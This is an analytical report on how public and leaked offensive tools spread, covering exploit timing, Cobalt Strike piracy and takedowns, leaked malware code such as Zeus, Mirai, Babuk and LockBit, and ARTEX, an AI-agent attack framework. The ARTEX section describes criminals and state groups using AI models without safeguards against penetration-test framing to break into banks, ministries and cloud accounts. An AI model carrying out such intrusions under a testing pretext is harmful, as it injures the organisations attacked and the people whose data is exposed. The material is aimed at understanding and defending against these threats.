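In the 2020 study, attackers were already using about 21 per cent of the flaws before any exploit code was public. Researchers often study a flaw because somebody is exploiting it, and then publish what they find.

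The way attacks are detected also exaggerates the difference between flaws with and without public exploit code. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which describes the first version of the model, notes that its data come from sensors that recognise attacks by their signatures and may miss some. Signatures are easier to write for exploits that anyone can download, so attacks with private exploits are more likely to go uncounted. Some of the detections are authorised tests, and testers rely heavily on public tools.

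The 98-day head start has a problem of its own, because the study counts days from the release of the patch. Suppose two flaws become public on 1 January and attacks on both begin on 1 April. The first has a patch from the start, and exploit code follows in February. The second also has exploit code in February, but no patch until 1 March. Attacks began 90 days after the patch in the first case and 31 days after it in the second, although the attackers did the same thing in both. Exploit code is more likely to come before the patch when the patch is late, so some of the 98 days may only reflect late patches.

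Evidence from a criminal market suggests that some of the effect is real. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months gaining admission to a Russian forum where exploits sold for $150 to $8,000. Expensive exploits were less likely to appear in widespread attacks. If price deters criminals, free code should attract more of them. The forum's administrators also stopped a member from selling a Windows exploit for $3,000 because it was public, or soon would be. They evidently expected buyers to be able to get it for free.

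Even so, the size of the effect is unknown. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites research by Mitra and Ransbotham in which premature disclosure did not seem to increase the volume of attacks. Public code plausibly leads to more attacks, and there is decent support for this, but a multiple such as 15 is probably well above the true effect.

### Why mass attackers stick with old exploits

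The same 2021 paper suggests why most public exploits go unused. It considers mass attackers, who want many machines and don't care whose they are. Developing a new exploit costs a lot upfront, while reusing an old one costs almost nothing. A "work-averse" attacker therefore keeps using the old exploit until it no longer earns enough.

In the model, the number of machines that an exploit can still reach shrinks steadily as people install patches. The best time to add a new exploit is

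T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r the revenue from each vulnerable machine, M the number of extra machines the new exploit would reach, λ the rate at which people patch and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more to develop, and less time if it would reach more extra machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program adds no machines, so the model predicts that mass attackers will rarely develop one.

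Allodi and colleagues tested this on more than two million records of paired attacks, also from Symantec. Mass attackers did mostly use one exploit per software version. When two attacks on similar machines were 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases. A new flaw became the more likely target only after about 800 days. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, similarly put the life of an exploit at two years.

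In one apparent exception, attackers used two exploits against Internet Explorer 7 that reached the same machines. The second was the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make. Public code similarly reduces the work of developing an exploit for everyone who can use it, and AI that writes exploits from patches would reduce it further. The model implies that attackers would then switch exploits sooner and use more of them.

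The model is a simplification, and its variables explain only around 10 per cent of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might use few exploits for other reasons, such as a shortage of people able to write them. The data also date from July 2013 or earlier, before ransomware became a large industry.

Some attackers are faster now. The security company VulnCheck counted 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. Attackers had used nearly 30 per cent of them by the day their CVE entry appeared, up from 24 per cent a year earlier. A few of these flaws were already public elsewhere, but in many cases the first attackers cannot have been waiting for a Metasploit module.

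### BlueKeep

In May 2019 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows service for controlling a computer from a distance. The flaw, called BlueKeep, let an attacker run code on older versions of Windows without a password or any action by the user. A worm could have used it to spread, much as WannaCry used EternalBlue. Microsoft even issued patches for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, and the NSA publicly urged people to update. An internet scan that month found nearly a million vulnerable machines.

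Rapid7 released a Metasploit module for BlueKeep on 6 September, 115 days after the patch. The user had to specify the target's exact version and setup, and a wrong choice crashed the machine.

In late October, honeypots belonging to the British researcher Kevin Beaumont began to crash. Marcus Hutchins, who had registered WannaCry's kill-switch domain, examined the crash data and found code from the Metasploit module. The attackers were using it to install a cryptocurrency miner, and the malware did not spread by itself. Microsoft said its reports of Remote Desktop crashes had risen from about 10 to about 100 a day starting on 6 September, the day the module was released. BlueKeep is better evidence of causation than any of the statistics because criminals used the published code itself. However, they did little harm with it, and no worm appeared.

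Several things may have prevented a BlueKeep worm. The exploit often crashed its targets, and a crashed machine can't infect others. Defenders had nearly four months between the patch and the module, whereas EternalBlue leaked one month after its patch. Criminals could also get into many Remote Desktop servers by guessing weak passwords, so a work-averse attacker had little reason to make the exploit reliable. Finally, governments blamed states for both major worms of 2017, and no state is known to have tried to turn BlueKeep into another, though one probably could have.

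We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most, but it does show that a wormable flaw, many exposed machines and a free exploit are not enough to produce another WannaCry. Metasploit also added a module for EternalBlue in May 2017, but the NSA's own version had already been public for weeks.

### The dispute over releasing offensive tools

People in the security industry have argued for decades about whether publishing attack tools does more good than harm. In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, gave critics of publication better evidence. He compiled a list of 129 open-source offensive tools, searched malware samples and published investigations for signs of them, and mapped which groups used which tools. The users ranged from minor criminals to state espionage groups. Remote-control tools and code for hiding inside another program's memory were especially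 popular.

A map of this kind shows who used a tool, but not what they would have done without it. State groups could have written most of these tools themselves, and probably use public ones for much the same reasons that APT29 used DarkSword. A small gang without a developer might have had nothing comparable, so public tools probably add most to the capabilities of the least skilled attackers.

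Litvak also noticed that attackers tended to avoid tools that took real understanding to use. He suggested that developers make their tools more complicated, or build in unusual features that security products can easily recognise. Making tools more complicated would also inconvenience honest testers, but it would mostly stop the attackers who gain the most from free tools.

Supporters of publication reply that nobody can test a defence without attacking it. Modesti, Golightly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bridging the Gap* that authorised testers use essentially the same techniques as criminals, and that the payment-card industry has its own guidance for penetration tests. A small company could hardly afford a test if every tester had to write their own tools. Public tools also let security companies study an attack technique and write rules to detect it before they meet it in a client's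 network. If researchers stopped publishing, skilled attackers would still have their private tools, and defenders would know less about them.

This is a good argument for having public tools, but it doesn't justify publishing an exploit before people can protect themselves. A tester can wait a few weeks for a new module, and the evidence suggests that early release doesn't speed up repairs. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security recommend leaving more time between a patch and the release of exploit code, and praise Google's Project Zero for adding 30 days before it publishes full details. Rapid7 waited even longer before releasing its BlueKeep exploit.

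The harm from public tools is easier to measure than the benefit, because researchers can count attacks that use the tools, however imperfectly, but nobody has a good count of the attacks that testing and better detection prevented. The present evidence therefore makes it hard to justify either a ban or the confident claim that publication makes everyone safer. Some vendors have tried to avoid the choice by selling their tools only to customers they have checked, which works only as long as criminals can't get a copy.

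## Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is the best-known product of this kind. Professional testers have paid for it since 2012 to imitate a skilled intruder inside a client's network, and criminals have used pirated copies for much of that time. In 2023 its owner, the American software company Fortra, began working with Microsoft, the courts and later the police to stop criminals from using those copies. This is the best-documented attempt to reverse the spread of a hacking tool to ordinary criminals.

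### What Beacon gives an operator

Attackers normally use Cobalt Strike, a post-exploitation framework, after an exploit, a stolen password or a malicious attachment has given them access. MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a single system with functions for every stage of an attack that the catalogue lists. Cobalt Strike also uses other well-known tools, including Metasploit and Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows.

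The implant, called Beacon, contacts a server the operator controls at regular intervals, collects any waiting commands and sends back the results. Sophos explains that these requests look like those of a browser or an automatic updater, so they blend into a company's ordinary traffic. Through Beacon, an operator can copy files, steal passwords, gain further privileges and install more Beacons on neighbouring machines. Ransomware crews do most of this before they encrypt anything, because locking one employee's laptop rarely forces a company to pay.

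Criminals showed little interest in DanderSpritz, the leaked NSA framework for the same stage of an attack as Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike was much easier to adopt. It had public manuals and training videos, and its developers kept it working on current versions of Windows because their customers needed that.

### How criminals got around the licence

The main barrier to obtaining Cobalt Strike was vetting. Fortra checks who its buyers are and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls, and the software checks for a valid licence. Price was never much of an obstacle. According to ThreatDown's *Google publishes Yara rules for Cobalt Strike*, a new licence cost $3,500 per user for a year and a renewal $2,585, so even RAND's lone professional with a $10,000 budget could have afforded one.

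Vetting controls only the original sale. The program then runs on the customer's computers, and anyone who steals or is given a copy can look for the licence check and remove it. One person with the skill to do that can supply cracked copies to everyone else. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that criminals typically steal older versions and crack them.

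In late 2020 someone posted a decompiled version of Cobalt Strike on GitHub, with the program turned back into readable source code and the licence check disabled. Criminals were already using the tool heavily. The security firm Proofpoint counted 161 per cent more malicious use in 2020 than in 2019, and most of 2020 had passed before the code appeared. Darktrace, a British security company, writes that the leak suddenly made the tool readily available, but it also cites a finding from before the leak that 66 per cent of ransomware attacks involved Cobalt Strike. Earlier cracked copies had already made the tool free, so the GitHub code probably helped criminals most by making it easier to alter.

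By 2022 there were too many cracked copies to withdraw. According to Security Affairs, Google's researchers collected 275 different files from 34 release versions, ranging from 1.44, released in 2012, to 4.7, then the newest. That is about eight files per version, which suggests that many people had made or modified their own copies.

### Criminals and states with the same tool

Well-funded criminal groups and state-linked spies accounted for about 66 per cent of the Cobalt Strike campaigns Proofpoint saw from 2016 to 2018, and 15 per cent from 2019 to 2021, according to TechRepublic's *How legitimate security tool Cobalt Strike is being used in cyberattacks*. Proofpoint's research director concluded that profit-seeking attackers now had tools much like those of government-backed attackers.

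The skilled groups' share could have fallen even if they used the tool as often as before. Suppose they ran 66 campaigns in each period. If the total rose from 100 to 440, their share would drop from 66 to 15 per cent, and a rise that large is plausible for a tool whose use more than doubled in a single year. Some of the drop may also come from campaigns that Proofpoint could not link to any known group. Either way, the figures are good evidence that many less capable attackers had started using the tool.

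The DFIR Report's *Cobalt Strike, a Defender's Guide* (2021), by a group that publishes detailed accounts of intrusions, says attackers used Cobalt Strike in most of the group's cases. Microsoft has seen ransomware crews use cracked copies to deploy Conti, LockBit and other extortion software, and associates those copies with the attacks on Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica. Microsoft also links the ransomware families involved to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. These attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy, though nobody knows how many would have failed if the attackers had used a different tool.

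States also turned to Cobalt Strike. The SolarWinds intruders used Beacon, as did a Chinese espionage group known as APT40, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Microsoft has seen attackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies. These governments have their own programmers, but investigators find it harder to identify an attacker when everyone uses the same tool, according to an argument from Proofpoint's report quoted by SecureWorld (2021). If the victim employs testers who use Cobalt Strike, its security staff may mistake the attack for a test. Using a good existing product also frees a state group's developers for other work.

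Spies and criminal gangs therefore came to use similar tools, as gangs gained something close to a professional intruder's equipment and spies adopted what the gangs had. Their skills still differed more than their tools. The SolarWinds intruders wrote their own software to load Beacon without being noticed. Among criminals, the TrickBot group built its own modified version, while ordinary gangs used the copies they had downloaded.

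### The campaign against cracked copies

In November 2022, Google made the first large attempt to take Cobalt Strike back from criminals by publishing 165 detection rules for security products. Tech Newsday's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors' use of Cobalt Strike* explains that cracked copies were typically one release behind the commercial version, so Google wrote rules for every version except the current one. Security products could then block most criminals without blocking testers who had paid for the latest release. The rules would fail if somebody cracked the latest release too, or altered an old copy enough to avoid detection.

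On 31 March 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which hospitals and other health bodies share security information, won an order from a federal court in New York allowing them to disrupt the servers criminals used to control cracked copies. They announced it on 6 April. They could now notify internet providers and national response teams, who would help take the servers offline and cut the attackers off from infected machines. The case included copyright claims because the criminals were using altered code that belonged to Microsoft and Fortra. Microsoft said the action would not be "one and done" and expected the criminals to try again.

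Britain's National Crime Agency led police from several countries in Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation that ended with a coordinated week of takedowns in late June 2024. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, who took down 593 of them. But a takedown does not delete the criminal's copy of the software, which can be run again from a new server that is cheap to rent.

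In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed in the wild had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. By then, servers stayed up for an average of less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. News outlets repeated the 80 per cent figure, including The Record in *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, but it comes from Fortra, which did not explain how it counted.

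The method of counting could make a large difference. Suppose criminals set up 100 servers a week and each survives for ten weeks, so 1,000 are running at any time. If takedowns shorten a server's life to two weeks, only 200 are running, a fall of 80 per cent, although criminals are still setting up 100 a week. Fortra may have counted in a way that avoids this problem. Even if it did not, shorter-lived servers are a nuisance to an attacker who wants to stay in a network for months, though they matter less to a gang that can finish in a few days.

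### Whether capability fell

Attackers had other frameworks to turn to. Brute Ratel is a commercial rival, also sold to vetted testers, and cracked copies of it were circulating by the autumn of 2022. Sliver, Havoc and the newer AdaptixC2 are free. Several months before the court order, Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* noted that some attackers had already switched to Brute Ratel and similar tools. The campaign can't have started that switch, although it probably encouraged it.

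Attackers were using substitutes for Cobalt Strike in 2025 and 2026, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the gap these tools filled. Unit 42 found AdaptixC2 on victims' systems in May 2025. In November 2026 the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* listed AdaptixC2 and vshell, another remote-control tool, among the programs that recent attackers had installed after breaking in. Researchers were still finding Cobalt Strike on suspicious servers that month. Nobody seems to have published a count of all the main frameworks over the years of the campaign, so we can't tell whether their total use fell.

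The campaign very probably reduced criminal use of Cobalt Strike, but there is no good evidence that it reduced what criminals could do after a break-in by anything close to 80 per cent. Some gangs must have lost time learning a new framework, and the least skilled may have lost the most. But defenders had spent a decade learning to recognise Beacon, so an attacker who switches to a less familiar implant may be harder to catch for a while.

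The legal method would also be hard to use against free tools. Fortra could claim copyright because it had sold licences and forbidden copying, whereas the developer of a free framework has already given everyone permission to copy it and loses no sales when criminals do. Police can still seize servers that criminals use, whichever software is on them, but they have to identify the crime first.

### ARTEX

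Cobalt Strike leaves most decisions to a human operator, while ARTEX, a Chinese-made testing tool released in July 2026, hands many of them to AI agents. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents scan the target, try ways in and, if one works, look for passwords and data. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator chooses. It works with Claude and GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and cheap and had no observable safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing.

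ARTEX's developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, put it on GitHub for free, so nobody had to crack a licence to use it. The developer said it was for authorised tests. A paid version, ARTEX PRO, was also available. On 7 October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that somebody had used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions, and the developer withdrew it the next day. It had been public for about ten weeks, and by then other people had archived, translated and renamed it. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes attackers using one of the altered copies in November to search for passwords and break into Amazon cloud accounts.

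Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, a post for the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 1,465 exposed hosts on 5 November. Eight days later the FBI, citing Censys, put the number at over 1,600. These machines exposed the console, the web page where an operator gives the agents their instructions. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, a post for the cloud security company Wiz, explain that ARTEX made this page reachable from the internet by default, and that many operators never changed the standard password. A stranger could log in to those operators' consoles, but could learn little more about the others than that they existed.

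The count of 1,465 hosts is a poor estimate of how many criminals had ARTEX. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that about 650 of the hosts belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves around 815 distinct installations. Some of those belonged to honest testers. Censys found Cobalt Strike, vshell, AdaptixC2 or another common attack tool on 155 hosts, but testers use such tools too. The scan also missed every console behind a firewall, so the true number of installations could well be higher than 1,465, even though fewer than 1,465 of those it found were hostile.

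Thirty-two publicly readable file directories on these hosts contained exploits, implants and tools for moving through Windows networks. One included an operator's entire home directory, with a history of typed commands. CrowdStrike uncovered the South Korean attacks partly because the attacker had left prompts and session histories in directories like these.

That attacker seems to have been an ordinary criminal, since researchers think the motive was money. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) describes an unidentified person who broke into several financial institutions. According to the FBI, the attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The entry points included a loan-enquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another. Neither was the bank's main website, and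 the FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding such neglected systems.

State-linked groups adopted ARTEX within weeks. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Chinese group Storm-0940 used it in a campaign against customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. The group targeted hundreds of organisations, made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. The FBI says the compromise exposed more than 2,250 customer accounts to the attackers.

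CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a second group with links to China used ARTEX for espionage. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) gives further details. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. A single ARTEX controller attacked targets in at least 14 countries in 11 days. Like the bank hacker, the group sometimes left the controller's files and the agents' transcripts exposed. No government or victim has publicly confirmed the account.

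*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) cites an Amazon investigation of other groups that stole keys to AI services and used them to run the agents that searched for more keys.

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. The public cases fit that claim but don't prove it, because investigators rarely know what an operator could have done alone. The cases are better evidence of increased scale. McCarthy and Ramati followed one operator who attacked more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November, using over 220 internet addresses against a single target. The attack was noisy, and the agents labelled their own accounts and files "pentest". At one victim, the operator still used stolen code repository credentials to get into the cloud environment and copy passwords and keys. Separately,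 the operator stole an access token from a running application and used it to take full control of a group of servers.

Attackers already use Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike as substitutes for ARTEX, and some have adapted general-purpose AI agents instead. At least 70 of the hosts Censys found were running CyberStrikeAI alongside ARTEX. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks, and advised defenders on how to tell it apart from the other tools.

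## Leaked source code of criminal malware, from Zeus to LockBit

The developer of ARTEX could withdraw it, but not the copies that others had already altered and renamed. Criminal malware developers have had the same problem since at least 2011, when the source code of Zeus, a leading banking-fraud kit, appeared on underground forums. Several more leaks followed, and together they show what happens when many people can modify a tool as well as use it.

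### Programs, source code and builders

A programmer who has a tool's source code can disguise the tool, add features, fix its faults, or move a useful function into another program.

A builder is a program that produces customised copies of a piece of malware. The user fills in a settings file, for example with the text of the ransom note and the folders to skip, and the builder generates a working copy with its own encryption keys. This takes no programming, but users can change only what the settings cover, so a builder gives them more control than a finished program and less than source code. The LockBit leak of 2022 consisted of a builder, while the Zeus, Carberp, Mirai, Babuk and Conti leaks included source code.

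Leaked ransomware code can stay useful for years. A patch closes the flaw an exploit depends on, but ransomware mostly reads and rewrites files, as ordinary programs do, so there is no single flaw to fix. Its users still need another way into the victim's network.

### Zeus and Carberp

Evgeniy Bogachev, who wrote Zeus, sold it with a licence that tied each copy to one computer. In March 2011 the Danish security firm CSIS saw the source code for sale on at least two underground forums, and about seven weeks later it was available for free. CSIS compiled the code and found that it worked, according to The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011). Researchers disagree about whether Bogachev or Aleksandr Panin, who wrote the rival kit SpyEye, leaked the code, according to the article *Gameover ZeuS* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

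Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) predicted that malware writers would develop the code further, and they soon did. By August, criminals could buy Ice IX, a kit based on the leaked code, for $1,800. Somebody had also added parts of Zeus to Ramnit, a worm that made up 17.3 per cent of the malicious software Symantec detected that July, according to eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild*. Ramnit already spread well and stole passwords, and the Zeus code gave it bank-fraud functions without its developers having to write them.

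Citadel was the most successful of the new kits. Sophos' *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer Gameover ZeuS* says the sellers of Ice IX and Citadel fixed bugs in Zeus and added features, such as recording video of the victim's screen and detecting the isolated machines on which researchers test malware. Softpedia says several unsuccessful variants came before Citadel, which ran for at least a year and a half until Microsoft announced in June 2013 that its control servers had been seized.

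Gameover Zeus, the most advanced version of Zeus, probably did not descend from the leaked code, though it often appears in lists of the leak's descendants, including the one in ThreatDown's *The life and death of the ZeuS Trojan*. The timeline in Sandee, Werner and Peterson's *Gameover Zeus* shows private builds of Zeus from September 2010, eight months before the leak, and Gameover grew out of these. Bogachev had stopped selling the kit openly and was supplying a smaller group. One private build already computed new domain names for its control servers, which made it harder to shut down. Gameover then let infected computers pass commands to one another, so police could not stop it by seizing one server. The group ran it from September 2011 to May 2014 and also used it for espionage, according to *GameOver Zeus*, a longer paper on the same operation.

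Carberp, another banking-fraud program, leaked in June 2013, and within days Krebs on Security reported fears of copycats. The following year, the security firm Trusteer found Zberp, which combined code from Carberp and Zeus. Kaspersky also traced the early versions of Carbanak, a backdoor, to Carberp. The gang behind Carbanak stole from banks' own systems instead of from their customers. This was a real advance, but it relied on watching bank employees at work for months and copying their procedures, a method that was not in Carberp's code.

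### Mirai

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory passwords. It then used them in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic until they stop responding. On 21 September 2016 it directed 623 gigabits per second at the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs, the largest attack the site had recorded. Nine days later Mirai's author, who used the name Anna-senpai, published the source code on a hacking forum. According to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), he hoped that other people's copies would help him hide his own botnet, the network of devices he had infected.

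*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, which Antonakakis, April and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2017, is the best account of what followed. From July 2016 to February 2017, they recorded traffic sent to 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai found new victims by contacting addresses at random. The researchers could recognize its probes because each carried a number that is normally random but that Mirai set equal to the address it was contacting. They recorded 116.2 billion such packets, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

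Those packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but that is a poor measure of the botnet's size because home devices often change address. The researchers instead counted how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour. Mirai reached about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and settled at 200,000 to 300,000. It rose briefly to 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February.

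To see who was running the copies, Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples of the malware and traced the servers that controlled them. The servers formed 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure. Clusters attacked one another's servers, which suggests that many had different operators, though the researchers could not prove that each one did.

Publishing the code increased the number of operators much more than the number of infected devices. Softpedia reported in mid-October that the botnet had more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the hourly counts. Most operators competed for the same badly protected devices, and the malware shut down rival programs on each device it infected. The one large increase in infections came on 26 November, when a variant began exploiting a flaw in the remote management of home routers. The variant also caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom,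 which soon patched its customers' routers, and infections fell again.

Changing the code did not guarantee success. The researchers estimated each cluster's relative size from how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up its domain names.

| Cluster | Most lookups in a day | Changes the researchers found | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61,440 | None | Dyn, game servers |
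| 1 (the original) | 58,335 | – | Krebs's blog, the hosting company OVH |
| 2 | 36,378 | New ways to infect routers, computed domain names, US military addresses no longer off limits | Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telecoms company |

Cluster 6 apparently used the published code with few changes. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, it attacked Dyn, a company that translates website names into internet addresses, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. Its operator was probably aiming at the PlayStation network, which used Dyn. Cluster 23 kept adding passwords for more kinds of device but ranked only 19th of the 33 clusters in lookups. The lookup data came from one American provider and are incomplete, because most infected devices were in South America and South-East Asia, but the difference between clusters 6 and 23 is large.

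Over five months, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Lonestar Cell was the most frequent victim, with 616 attacks. Other targets included Minecraft and RuneScape servers, companies that sell protection against DDoS attacks, two Chinese dissident websites and a Russian cooking blog. This mix resembles the targets of "booter" services, which attack whatever a customer pays them to.

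Mirai's code is still in use a decade later. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples, whose developers kept adding exploits and methods of attack. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) examines four later branches: Satori, Mukashi, Moobot and Sonic. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Mirai traffic was the third most common kind of network-layer DDoS attack that the internet company Cloudflare saw in the first quarter of 2025. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, which used 7,500 decoy devices, found that malware authors gradually adopted their competitors' strategies.

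### Babuk and the VMware servers

The ransomware gang Babuk appeared in January 2021. That September, one of its members published the source code of the gang's software for Windows, network storage devices and VMware ESXi. ESXi lets one physical server run many virtual computers, so an attacker who encrypts its files can disable dozens of a company's machines at once. Ransomware developers mostly knew Windows, but ESXi needs programs like those written for Linux.

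SentinelOne's 2023 study *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified 10 ransomware families whose ESXi versions drew on Babuk's code. The company's researchers compiled the leaked code to get a clean reference copy, then searched for other programs containing its ungrammatical log message "Doesn't encrypted files". They compared each match with the reference copy, function by function.

| Family | What it kept from Babuk | What was different |
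|---|---|---|
| XVGV, also called Babuk 2023 | Main program and encryption | More file types to encrypt |
| Play | File search and encryption | Mainly its own file extension and contact address |
| Mario, used by the Ransom House gang | File search and encryption | A long, detailed ransom note |
| A Conti prototype | File search and overall structure | Different encryption, better-organised code |
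| A sample resembling REvil's software | Many functions | Different encryption, more ESXi commands |

Play and Ransom House made few changes to the leaked code, but it still gave both groups new ways to attack. SentinelOne knew of no earlier Linux version of Play, and Ransom House had originally claimed only to steal data, not to encrypt it. SentinelOne concluded that groups with fewer resources were less likely to change the code significantly.

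The links to Conti and REvil are less certain. Conti's leaked chats show that it had trouble getting its ESXi software to work in early 2021, and a working version appeared in April 2022, so Conti may have borrowed from Babuk in between. But REvil was already using ESXi ransomware in June 2021, three months before Babuk's code leaked. SentinelOne suggests that the gangs may have hired the same developer or shared code privately, which would explain some of the resemblance without the leak.

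Criminals adopted Babuk's code more slowly than a leaked exploit. They had Hacking Team's Flash exploit within days, but SentinelOne saw few signs of Babuk's code in other ransomware until the second half of 2022. Part of the delay may only be apparent, because researchers paid little attention to Linux. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targets EXSi Devices* describes another customised descendant of Babuk, found in several attacks in 2022.

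The leak did not create the interest in ESXi either. Recorded Future's *In Before The Lock* (2023) estimates that ransomware targeting ESXi servers roughly tripled between 2021 and 2022, and it names ALPHV, LockBit and Black Basta among the suppliers. SentinelOne saw no obvious similarity between those gangs' ESXi programs and Babuk. The leading groups were attacking ESXi with their own software, and Babuk's code made it easier for others to follow. Delamotte, who wrote the SentinelOne study, told SC Media that criminals had probably also learned how valuable these targets were from a widely publicised campaign called ESXiArgs. SentinelOne found that ESXiArgs and Babuk had little in common beyond an open-source encryption method, although some reports had linked the campaign to Babuk's code.

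### Conti and the LockBit builder

In early 2022, after the Conti gang declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone sympathetic to Ukraine leaked the gang's files, including its source code. A hacking group called NB65 soon used a modified version of the code against Russian organisations. In January 2023 LockBit, then one of the most successful ransomware gangs, released LockBit Green, which reused much of Conti's code. LockBit could already write its own ransomware, so it may have wanted to attract affiliates who knew Conti's software.

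In September 2022, two Twitter accounts published slightly different copies of the builder for LockBit 3.0, then the current version of the ransomware. The security firm Arete blames a disgruntled affiliate. The files included a script that ran the whole process of producing a customised copy, and Kaspersky says using it requires no advanced programming skills.

Almost immediately, Kaspersky investigated an attack by a previously unknown group calling itself the National Hazard Agency. The group had replaced LockBit's ransom note with its own, which gave a price and an email address instead of sending victims to LockBit's negotiation site. The groups Bl00dy and Buhti also used the builder.

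Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* analyses 396 samples of LockBit 3.0. Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* reports that the leaked builders produced 312 of them. Many of the settings were still at their defaults, which Kaspersky put down to haste or laziness. In 77 samples, or 19 per cent, the ransom note did not mention LockBit. People outside the LockBit group probably made more than those 77, since a newcomer may keep a famous name to frighten victims.

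A later Kaspersky article, *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware*, reports incidents in Russia, Italy, Guinea-Bissau and Chile. In most of them, the attackers again used the default settings or something close to them. In one case, however, the attacker made a more dangerous version without writing any new code. The attacker had obtained an administrator's password and put it into the settings, so the ransomware could log in to other machines by itself. The attacker had also allowed several copies to run on each machine, and infected computers then kept attacking one another, including those already encrypted.

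### The leaks of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the operators of VanHelsing, a ransomware service about two months old, published part of their own source code after a former developer tried to sell it. The release included the builder for the Windows version, but the builder fetched its settings from the gang's control panel. Anyone who wanted to use it had to change the code or set up their own panel, so it took more work to use than LockBit's builder.

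The same month, somebody hacked LockBit and published an internal database, which exposed records of the gang's business but didn't give other criminals a new program.

Criminals were still using the older leaks in 2025, when a group advertised "Babuk Locker 2.0". Allender and Sirokova (2025), of the security company Rapid7, examined a sample and found that it was LockBit 3.0, renamed after another leaked ransomware family. A researcher who counted new names would have mistaken it for new ransomware. *Tracking the IoT botnets bloodline*, a 2025 conference paper, describes the same difficulty with botnets, where attackers reuse old code and make small changes to avoid detection.

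### How many copies improved on the original

The largest studies of malware source code have found many cases of reuse but don't show what share of copies are improvements. In *The MalSource Dataset*, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) collected the code of 456 pieces of malware from 1975 to 2016 and searched it for matching passages. They found 984 matches in programs written in C and C++, including overlaps between Zeus and a later banking kit called KINS, and between Carberp and Rovnix. A match alone doesn't show who copied whom, or whether anyone paid for the code. Calleja and colleagues also warn that their data cannot measure how common reuse is, because they could study only malware whose source code they could obtain.

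For *MASCOT* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of 6,032 Windows specimens from GitHub. They excluded copies that only renamed variables, changed settings or edited the description. This makes the collection better for tracing real development, but comparing the number of trivial changes with the number of improvements would require the excluded copies.

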